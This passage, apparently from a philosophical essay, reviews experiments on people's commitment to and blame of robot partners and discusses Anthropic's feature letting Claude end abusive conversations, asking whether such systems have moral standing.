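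In Székely and Michael's *Investing in Commitment*, 26 players who believed their partner was a person kept playing for about 86 seconds after a hard puzzle and 78 after an easy one. Another 26, who knew their partner was an algorithm, kept playing for about 99 seconds after a hard puzzle and 98 after an easy one. In *The Perception of a Robot Partner's Effort Elicits a Sense of Commitment*, Székely, Powell and colleagues later told 26 people that their partner was iCub, a humanoid robot in Genoa, and showed them videos of it practising. These players kept playing for about 84 seconds after a hard puzzle and 74 after an easy one, much like those who believed their partner was a person.

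The results suggest that people respond to what they believe about their partner, since its actual nature hardly varied. The players who knew their partner was an algorithm played longest of all, but for them the difference between hard and easy puzzles disappeared. The samples are small, and the groups came from different cities. The effect can also depend on what people compare the robot with. In *A Humanoid Robot's Effortful Adaptation Boosts Partners' Commitment* (Vignolo, Powell and colleagues, 2022), people taught the robot iCub by demonstration. They put more effort into repeating a demonstration for a robot that had adapted to them, but only if they had first taught it when it didn't adapt.

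None of this shows that players thought iCub could demand another minute of play. Someone can stay longer at a party because the host went to a lot of trouble, without thinking that the host could demand that they stay. The experiments on children who deserted a game are better evidence about standing because the partners protested. The closest robot study that Székely and colleagues mention is an earlier one by Kahn and others, in which an adult put a robot away in a closet while it pleaded to go on playing. Many of the children who had been playing with it objected that this was wrong. They evidently thought the robot deserved better treatment, though they may have been protecting it as they would a pet.

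### Blaming a robot

Stuart and Kneer (2021) showed in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, before ChatGPT existed, that people will blame a machine, which philosophers have often assumed they would find absurd. They asked 513 Americans about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. For some participants Jarvis was an employee, for others a company, and for the rest a robot "which can make its own decisions". In some versions Jarvis knew about the pollution, and in others Jarvis didn't. The pollution either made many people ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody fell ill.

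Participants in Stuart and Kneer's study judged the act about equally wrong whether Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot. Whether Jarvis knew of the danger affected their judgments much more. They blamed the company about as much as the employee. They also blamed the robot, but somewhat less. When they could choose a weaker description, that the robot "knew" only in scare quotes, they didn't prefer it.

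Strangely, participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suggest that participants were implicitly aware that blaming a robot could let the responsible humans escape blame. This is plausible, since it matters more who answers for an act once it has hurt somebody. If they are right, some participants were willing to judge the robot negatively but wanted a human to answer for the illness.

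Participants rated only how wrong the act was and how much blame Jarvis deserved. Someone could give the robot six out of seven for blame without thinking that it should apologise, or that a sick neighbour could demand anything of it. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte's self-driving taxi is blameworthy in this limited sense. Participants also read that the robot knew things and made its own decisions, so they didn't have to decide whether a real robot could.

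Even if later studies found that people demand apologies from robots and offer their own in return, this wouldn't establish that robots have standing. On Gilbert's account, both parties must create a joint commitment together, so one person sincerely treating a robot as a partner isn't enough. On Darwall's account, nobody confers basic authority on anyone, and people can be wrong about who has it. Slave owners, for example, mistakenly treated slaves as having no standing. People can presumably also mistake something without standing for something that has it, like the man in one of Michael and Salice's examples who gets angry at his phone for failing to give him the address of a party, as though it had betrayed him.

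Leibo and colleagues think communities confer personhood because it is useful, and on that view the evidence about people's reactions matters more. But a community still has to decide to confer personhood, and pressing a button a few seconds later in a dull game isn't a decision to give a robot rights.

### A chatbot that can end a conversation

In August 2025, Anthropic announced in *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) that these two models could end conversations in its consumer chat products in extreme cases of persistent harm or abuse. Ending a conversation this way looks a little like enforcing a demand. Requests that might lead to this include ones for sexual material involving children, according to Fiona Jackson's *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations and Protect 'Model Welfare'* (2025).

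Someone who hangs up on an abusive caller often means "You can't talk to me like that." But people also leave a room because it is too hot, without demanding anything of anyone. We have to look at why Anthropic lets Claude leave a conversation to tell which of these its exit resembles. Anthropic wrote that it was highly uncertain whether Claude has moral status, now or in the future, and that it was looking for inexpensive ways to reduce risks to its models' welfare, in case they have any. It also thought that letting Claude leave had some relevance to alignment and to its safeguards against misuse.

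This is a reason to protect Claude from possible distress, and it would apply equally to an animal that could suffer but couldn't make demands. Anthropic didn't say that users owe Claude civility, or that Claude may hold them to it. A company could also let its telephone staff hang up on abusive callers purely to keep the staff from resigning. The staff would have standing to object to the abuse whatever the company's reason was, but whether Claude has such standing is in question.

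The feature also gives a user little chance to answer to Claude. According to *Claude Models Can Now End Conversations in Extreme Cases, Says Anthropic*, the thread locks when Claude ends it, but the user can immediately start a new conversation or branch off from an earlier message in the old one. A user who regretted the abuse couldn't apologise in the locked thread. If they branched off from a point before the abuse began, Claude would have nothing to forgive in that branch.
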